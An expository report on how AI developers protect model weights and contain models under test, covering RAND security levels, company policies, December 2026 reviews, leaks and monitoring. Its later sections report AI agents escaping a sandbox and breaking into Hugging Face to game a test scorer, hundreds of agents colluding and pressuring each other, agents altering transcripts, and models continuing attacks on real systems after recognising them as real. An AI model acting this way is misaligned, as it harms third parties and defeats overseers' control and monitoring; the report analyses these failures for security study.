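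The developer then has to rely on guards, locked cages and cameras to keep people away from the servers. These can work, but the Pentagon's missile defence sites and Y-12 had them too, and some were broken or unused. Enclaves would still make theft harder for remote attackers and for administrators who cannot touch the hardware. Anyone who claims that weights are safe because they are in an enclave should therefore say who can get near the machine.

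Enclaves have also failed against attacks that need no physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software-only attack that defeated AMD's protection against data tampering, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. A software attack reflects worse on a manufacturer than TEE.fail does, because enclaves are meant to resist malicious software on the server.

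### A cipher that earned trust in public

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the usual example of a design that people trust because its workings are public. The US government began an open competition in 1997, and cryptographers around the world spent several years looking for weaknesses in the fifteen designs entered before the government chose one by two Belgian researchers. AES now protects government and critical infrastructure networks, as ETSI acknowledged when it decided to publish its own ciphers.

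Open review cannot prove that a cipher is secure, for the reasons Herley gives, but it makes the absence of a known break more informative, because many skilled people have had the opportunity to find one and a good reason to publish it. TETRA's ciphers went decades without a published break, but hardly anyone outside a small approved group had been able to look for one.

Buyers still need to know that a product uses the reviewed design faithfully. The weakened option Midnight Blue found in Sepura's end-to-end encryption was an altered version of AES. Public review of AES could not have alerted users to the change, because such products usually come with strict confidentiality agreements.

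## Protecting frontier model weights: what developers claim and what reviews found

Voting machine manufacturers insisted that their products were secure in normal use. Some AI developers claim less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude and Mythos models, publicly describes which attackers its defences should stop and concedes that they are not good enough against the most capable states. Readers can compare its claims with a stated threat model, which few operators in earlier cases offered, but they still have to take most of the details on trust.

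### RAND's scale for attackers and defences

In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out the security scale that developers, critics and journalists now use. The RAND report lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights and sorts them into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, non-trivial access to data or networks, physical access, attacks on the supply chain, and human intelligence, which includes bribing or threatening staff. Only one of the nine is specific to AI, and most of the others would have been familiar to the auditors who visited missile defence sites.

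The RAND team divided attackers into five classes according to the people, time and money behind an operation, and matched a security level to each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the largest such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
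| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for reaching that level, describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly thwart" the attackers listed for that level.

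A security level is a forecast by experts about which attackers would fail to get in. A company can check the forecast for the lower levels by hiring testers with similar resources. It can't realistically do this for SL4, which would take a hundred testers a year, or SL5, which would take a thousand testers several years. For those levels, a reviewer has to judge whether the measures in place would be enough. Herley's point about lists of security goals also applies to that judgement.

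Stolen weights are dangerous partly because they do not include all of the developer's safeguards. Anthropic offers its Fable 5 model to the public and Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the two models have identical weights and that Fable 5 has broader filters to block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

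When an early version of the RAND work came out, Nevo worried mainly about future models. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he called it "eminently plausible" that models would matter for national security within two years. The government's tests with Mythos in 2026 suggest that his estimate was close.

### Why research know-how is harder to guard

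A developer can say where its weights are stored, but its research know-how, such as a technique that makes training cheaper, is scattered across the company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapts RAND's framework to this know-how. It identifies 44 routes of attack in nine categories and proposes five levels of protection, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same kinds of attacker.

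An insight can be recorded in source code, a document, a chat message or an experimental system, or simply remembered by a researcher. Sometimes a brief conversation or a glance at a screen is enough to pass it on. Model weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they are very large and take time to copy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes limits on how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights, but such limits will not stop someone from taking a technique that fits in a paragraph. In a hypothetical case where the weights fill one terabyte and the system lets out one megabyte a second, copying them takes more than 11 days, and the defenders have that long to notice.

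Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central remedy in their framework. The developer keeps complete insights in as few places as possible and applies the same "need to know" rule that Teixeira's unit had relaxed. AI researchers have a stronger reason than that unit did to relax the rule, because they often make progress by hearing about each other's experiments.

ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary business security. ISL3 adds a formal system for classifying insights, controls on insiders, segmented networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer might need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could require government help and years of preparation.

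Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave developers to decide which insights deserve this protection, and the choice isn't obvious. A thief who has an insight still needs the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. But weights lose much of their value when a better model comes out, while a good training technique may improve several generations of models.

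### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic's main security standard is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is not equivalent to RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". An earlier version of its policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, lists these attackers as hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and states that use broad, untargeted techniques.

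Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both groups and described the revision as minor. Eight days later, it announced that it had activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

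Anthropic appears to have narrowed the standard to one it could meet. This is awkward for a policy meant to tie security to the danger of the models, because the threat from insiders had not fallen in those eight days. But a company informs the public better by describing its defences accurately than by leaving a stricter promise in place and breaking it.

When Anthropic put the standard into force, it said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software.

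Anthropic's claims for these defences do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws, according to its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of stopping these attackers.

Anthropic's admission of its own weakness is credible because it is embarrassing and could worry customers. Its claim that no competitor does better is less reliable, since Anthropic presumably hasn't inspected their systems and the claim makes its own position easier to defend.

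The Risk Report also lists ten of Anthropic's security controls, including two-person approval, hardware keys for logging in, and divided networks. The company attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them and did not identify which six. It has a good reason, since the caveats might help an attacker, but readers can't tell how well more than half of the controls work.

An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted text could help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can request such a review. It had not done so for this report, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). He said he would have requested one.

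Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are also making attackers more capable faster than defences are improving. Finally, Anthropic is making it harder to copy its models' capabilities in other ways, such as distillation, in which competitors train their own models on Claude's answers. This makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

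### What Anthropic recommends but does not promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its industry recommendations for more dangerous models are much stricter and would likely mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

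This would be needed for two kinds of model. The first could do the work of the world's few leading specialists in designing new biological or chemical weapons. The second could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or at least double the pace of AI progress. Under the recommendations, developers of the second kind should also make sure that insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, could not use a model to cause a catastrophe.

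Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has promised to follow them in some circumstances where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. This argument has some force when applied to pausing training, since a pause by one company might achieve little. It is weaker for security, because a company that protects its weights better removes one target for thieves even if its competitors do nothing, although it would bear the cost alone.

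Anthropic also had a practical reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the February changes, mentions RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. RAND made that remark about SL5, so it is a good reason for a company not to promise SL5 on its own, but a poor one for not promising SL4, the level Anthropic recommends.

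Anthropic measures how close its models are to replacing its researchers, so the point at which it would recommend SL4 is not entirely hypothetical. In one test, CoBench, models diagnose problems from Anthropic's past research. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and an unreleased model 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would correspond to a model that could fully replace its research staff. The unreleased model is for internal use only, but its weights would be at least as valuable to a thief as those of the models on sale.

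### Whether the cloud companies count as insiders

Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic's policy covered attacks by corporate espionage teams. The critic took this to include espionage by the hosting companies themselves, thought Anthropic was unlikely to be able to resist it, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaching its own policy.

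Anthropic could argue that its standard excludes sophisticated insiders, and that a cloud company's engineer who can reach the weights is one. The critic had considered the section on insiders and disagreed. If the exclusion covers everyone with privileged access at a supplier, Anthropic is promising much less. Those people work for some of the largest technology companies in the world, some of which also develop competing models.

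The critic's argument shows that the policy was ambiguous, but not how good the hosting companies' security is. A large cloud company may well have better security than the AI developers that rent its machines, so hosting weights there could protect them against criminals while exposing them to the host. Secure enclaves are one answer, but TEE.fail showed that they do not protect against someone who can physically tamper with the server.

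### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

OpenAI bases its security promises on how dangerous a model is. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls that meet a "High" standard for models that could greatly increase existing risks of severe harm. The framework describes this standard by kinds of control, such as access management and layered defences, and does not translate it into a RAND level. For a still more dangerous "Critical" model, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

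OpenAI's promise to halt is stronger than anything Anthropic's plan commits Anthropic to, but OpenAI would decide both when a model had become "Critical" and which controls were adequate. The "High" standard also doesn't list the attackers it covers, so it is hard to tell whether a theft by a foreign intelligence service, for example, would mean that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. In the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it recommended security generally aligned with SL2 for models that could give significant help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. It recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations apply once a model reaches a given capability, so they do not show which security level the company has reached. The company also said that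 its adoption of such measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

Google DeepMind's SL2 is a low bar for a model that could help with a mass-casualty weapon. It should stop one professional with a few weeks and $10,000, but a well-funded terrorist group would be in the next class of attacker up. Google's actual security may be far above SL2, since it runs its own data centres and has defended itself against state hackers for many years, but the framework does not require it to be.

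### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. The sources put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

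EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) give much the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, rates both companies simply as below SL3. The difference matters because a company at SL3 should probably stop a criminal syndicate, and a company below it might not. Both ratings are below SL4, the first level that RAND designed with state hackers in mind.

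Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that people had been warning about this for years. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

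Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Neither company immediately answered a request for comment from Reuters, which could not independently verify the story.

Anthropic's objection is a serious challenge to the exact rating, because an outside reviewer has to rely on what a company publishes and what people will say about it, and can easily overlook a control that works well. But better access does not always produce a better score, as the consultant's review of MORSECORP showed. Reviewers inside Anthropic might also have found controls that exist on paper but don't work.

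The objection matters much less for the main finding. Anthropic had said four months earlier that attackers of this kind were beyond its defences, so the reviewers did not need access to its systems to reach that conclusion. Rosen's more specific point is also plausible for Anthropic. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders, such as disgruntled employees, but ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard and still fall short of SL3.

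The public has less evidence about OpenAI, which had not described its security in RAND's terms. That evidence consists of statements by Rosen and two anonymous sources. The statements may be true, but outsiders could check them only with a published review or a detailed reply from OpenAI.

Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach the higher security standard. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state espionage, said that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how such spies work, but the CIA's own experts did not prevent the loss of its hacking tools.

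### Leaks, thefts and tests so far

The best-known losses of model weights involved people who had received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to remove the weights but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. It released later versions of Llama for anyone to download.

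In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a version of one of the company's older models and said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Every organisation that receives a copy of a model's weights therefore has to protect them as well. Because no attacker had to defeat either company's defences, the leak isn't evidence of how well a developer can protect weights that it keeps to itself.

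The clearest case of insider theft involved know-how. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he had uploaded thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The documents described the chips in the data centres where Google trains AI models and the software that connects those chips.

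Google used office badges and monitored its network, but Ding's uploads went on for about a year. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was there while he was in China. Ding was an ordinary engineer with legitimate access. He took material that RAND later described as harder to guard than weights, and there is no sign that he took weights too.

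OpenAI has lost know-how too. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board but decided not to make the incident public, because no customer data had been stolen.

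In September 2026 the security company Hacktron reached private OpenAI code with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as part of a bug-hunting programme in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) described this as the latest in a series of breaches. It is weaker evidence about the security of OpenAI's model weights than about its code, because a developer may store weights separately and guard them more closely.

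Outsiders have also used a restricted model without stealing it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights or customer data.

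Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Its own monitoring had not flagged it in time. The contractors never had a copy of the model, so Anthropic could end their access completely.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning one whose weights are not released. The accounts of the December 2026 reviews describe such a theft as a danger but cite no case of it. This is mildly reassuring, because criminals might try to sell stolen weights or post them online, where somebody would probably recognise them, as happened with Mistral's. But a theft for a foreign government that kept quiet could go unnoticed, as the CIA's task force warned, and OpenAI's handling of the 2023 intrusion shows that a company may not announce an intrusion it has noticed.

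### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out how to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from leading AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of its standard, which appeared in March 2026 and covers 43 controls. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

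The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it doesn't ask them to operate at that level all the time. It wants them to prepare enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore deals with measures that take years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip manufacturers to change their designs.

A developer at SL5 would train its models and run them internally on an air-gapped network. Within that network, the machines that hold the weights would sit in an even more isolated zone, which the draft calls a Weight Enclave (a set of machines in one building, not a secure enclave in a processor). Only tested and approved software could run there, and a physical limit on the outgoing connection would keep anyone from sending out the weights even if the other defences failed.

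The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. They would have almost no windows and no wireless devices. Shielding would keep radio signals from leaking out. People would enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

These rules would slow down research. Engineers could not write and try out code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because every program would first have to pass testing. That would affect both training and research on a model's internal workings. To limit the slowdown, Thiergart and colleagues would allow faster experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with no direct access to the weights.

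The draft might also rule out a common way of training large models, in which several distant data centres share the work and exchange large amounts of data. Each zone for weights must stay in one building, and transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest, speculatively, that someone could carry data between the centres once a day to synchronise them. They would reconsider the rule if someone could show that long-distance connections are secure enough.

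Some of the requirements are beyond what any developer can meet today. A company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, so the draft presents its five-tier vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly come, and raises the question of whether the government should take part. Current AI chips also fall short. For example, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor.

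Developers would have to bring a great deal of outside data and code across the air gap to train their models, and either could contain something harmful, as the flash drive did at Central Command in 2008. Thiergart and colleagues would hold everything in a separate area until software had screened it, with people reviewing what the software flagged. They admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, the attackers SL5 is supposed to stop. Unless researchers make a breakthrough in screening, a developer could adopt every measure in the draft and still leave attackers a known way in.

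The timetable may also be too slow. The task force intends SL5 mainly to protect a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that models might be one or two years from building their successors on their own. If either forecast is right, the models that most need SL5 could exist before the buildings do. This is a good reason to start the slow work now, even for a developer that doubts it will ever need the full standard.

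The draft also includes a potential attacker missing from RAND's table, the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights to computers outside the developer's control or sabotage research from within. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat and expect many of the defences against states to help with it, but the first version contains no measures designed specifically for it.

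## Test environments and monitoring systems for AI models

AI developers have to contain their models as well as protect them from theft. They often test a new model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The agent usually runs in a sandbox during testing, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent can affect.

A developer's claim that a sandbox is sealed can fail in the same ways as a plant operator's claim that a system is air-gapped. Somebody may have unknowingly left a connection open, or the agents may need software from outside. Developers also assume that agents can do only what their permissions allow, but military testers got around an access limit that was in place on a weapon. Developers further assume that monitors cover everything the agents do and that somebody will act on an alert.

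These assumptions matter a great deal in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such tests without some of the safeguards that their released models have, because those safeguards would hide how much a model can do. This leaves little to stop the agents if the sandbox fails.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing website Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools that sort through security alerts, shut the intruder out, and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know who was behind the agents or which model they used.

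OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers while they were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it ran such tests in a "highly isolated environment". The agents had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, according to its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the agents got past the restrictions by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

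The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, though nobody had told them to attack it. Some of them may have had no honest way to pass. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had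 been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI initially said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which is true only in a narrow sense. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert that started its investigation, on 19 July, concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two days before that alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

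On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Identifying the source had taken nine days from the first break-in and required evidence from both companies. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

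OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, so they took the service offline and made repairs. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

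OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much the communication mattered. This resembles the Teixeira case more than the weapon tests in which operators did not read their logs. People saw the warning signs, but no one with the authority to stop what was happening acted on them.

OpenAI was already using automated monitors to check the reasoning its models write out as they work for signs of misconduct. These monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but OpenAI had not turned them on for these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

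That estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it describes how an improved system would have performed on an incident OpenAI had already studied in detail. An alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the research model that had driven most of the attack, and paused some of its training. It then began rebuilding its research systems, assuming that agents may take over any single part of them. Risky code must now run in a virtual machine with two separate layers of network restrictions, so that one failure does not open a path to the internet. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they use tools in training or tests.

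OpenAI now also expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Given what happened in June, this change may matter as much as the new technology, because the people who want a test to continue now have to justify it.

Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, with access to the company's code, documents and staff. Their report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported gaps in its coverage as of 21 July. OpenAI now also requires monitoring whenever models of its newer Astra class use tools. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks meant to let people step in before an incident escalates.

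OpenAI has also proposed a higher standard of evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind engineers already use for critical software. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

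### What Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence of them had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

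The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July, when it published its account, hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Without the review, these break-ins might never have been discovered. Hugging Face, by contrast, had caught its intruder within days.

An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either of them knowing. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to defeat any isolation. The case is closer to the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where staff trusted a firewall without knowing that a line bypassed it.

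Anthropic therefore argues that this was more an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet, but it explains less convincingly what some of them did there. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real organisation's data.

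Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short, and cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

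The review worked because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and, after OpenAI's announcement, knew what to look for. Anthropic says it or Irregular could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. OpenAI's search of its past tests also found a few outside accounts that its models had got into during other tests. Such searches let a developer warn the victims but happen too late to prevent the break-in.

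In September, Google confirmed a similar incident from May, in which its Gemini models broke into three companies during another test run by Irregular (Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The test was apparently set up wrongly, and Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies' systems (Kerns (2026), *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Two competing developers had relied on the same supplier to keep their tests isolated. A mistake by one testing company can therefore affect several developers, just as the flaws in one manufacturer's voting machines affected many counties.

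On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were relying on it to stay within its permissions.

### How far a model resembles an insider

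The draft SL5 standard compares a model with an insider, which is apt in that an agent starts inside the boundary, with access the developer has given it. OpenAI's agents first communicated with one another through ordinary access the company had provided, without exploiting any flaw. An outward-facing firewall does not protect against an agent with such access, just as it would not have protected against an airman with a top secret clearance.

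Agents can also influence one another to misbehave. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. They did so even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

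No human insider could have recruited hundreds of colleagues in a weekend. Recruitment on this scale also weakens two-person approval, which works against insiders because the second person may object. Two copies of the same model probably share many faults, so having one approve the other's actions is likely to offer less protection. However, the agents that refused show that copies do not always act alike.

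An agent's motives also differ from a person's. The agents in these cases were trying to complete the task they had been given. They had none of the debts, grievances or foreign paymasters that a background check looks for, and they presumably did not fear prison. Developers therefore have to look for trouble in the model's training and in the task. For example, OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

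A developer can also test a model by putting it in the same situation thousands of times, which no employer could do with an employee. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This evidence is useful if models behave the same way outside a test. Anthropic's models mistook the real internet for an exercise, and a model might also behave well in an exercise because it recognises that it is being tested.

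Developers can usually see far more of what a model is doing than supervisors can see of what a person is doing. Teixeira's supervisors had to guess why he was reading about Ukraine, whereas OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning. However, the agents tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The two findings may concern different copies of the records. In the cases the outside investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, so the incident is weak evidence about how well monitoring would work against a model that was hiding its actions from its developers.

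A developer can switch a model off and lock away its weights, while a government cannot make an insider forget a secret. But to shut a model down completely, the developer has to know where every copy is running. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. Six days later, it found and shut down another version.

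## How much the audit record proves, and how far it applies to AI developers

Anthropic's models began breaking into real systems in April 2026, but the company found out only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The number of known failures depends on how many there are, who has looked, and what they chose to publish. The cases from missile defence sites, nuclear plants and voting machines are worrying, but they are not a random sample.

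### How cases get into the record

Auditors tend to look where they expect problems, or where problems would do the most harm. GAO chose some weapon programmes because they had many connections to other weapons, and some of the companies that McGurk's teams assessed had already suffered an intrusion. This is a sensible use of auditors' time, but it can make failure look more common than it is.

Publicity further skews the record toward failures. Three activists reached the uranium building at Y-12, and few people would have heard about the break-in if guards had caught them at the first fence. An operator whose classified network passes a hard test also has good reason to keep the result secret, since adversaries could use it to decide where not to waste effort. Some of the best-defended systems may therefore never appear in the public record.

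Other omissions make the audited systems look more secure than they are. The Pentagon also classifies bad test results, and unnoticed intrusions appear in no report. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

The 2018 missile defence audit illustrates how much the choice of sites matters. The auditors visited 5 of 104 sites, and the public version of the audit doesn't give the findings site by site. If all five had a serious flaw, and if the auditors had picked them at random, they could have said with 95 percent confidence that at least about 55 percent of all the sites were flawed. This is because the chance of picking five flawed sites would be about *p*⁵, where *p* is the fraction of all sites that are flawed, and *p*⁵ reaches 5 percent when *p* is about 0.55.

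So five visits can reveal a widespread problem if the sites are chosen at random, but here the auditors chose them. If they had somehow picked the only five bad sites, the true share of bad sites would be 5 in 104, or less than 5 percent. They would have found the same thing if every site were bad, so their findings don't establish a failure rate.

Better evidence about failure rates comes from programmes that test nearly everything of a certain kind. Pentagon testers examined weapons that had reached a certain stage of development, whether or not anyone suspected a weakness, and found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major programmes they tested. California set out to review every voting system it expected to keep using, and the red teams compromised all three systems they received. These results strongly support a high failure rate for weapons in development and for American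 voting machines of that period. There is no similar evidence for classified networks or nuclear plants.

A biased record can still refute a general claim. After agent.btz, for example, officials need evidence about a particular classified network to show that it is safe.

### What a clean test is worth

Failure rates also affect how much an operator should learn from a test that finds nothing. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

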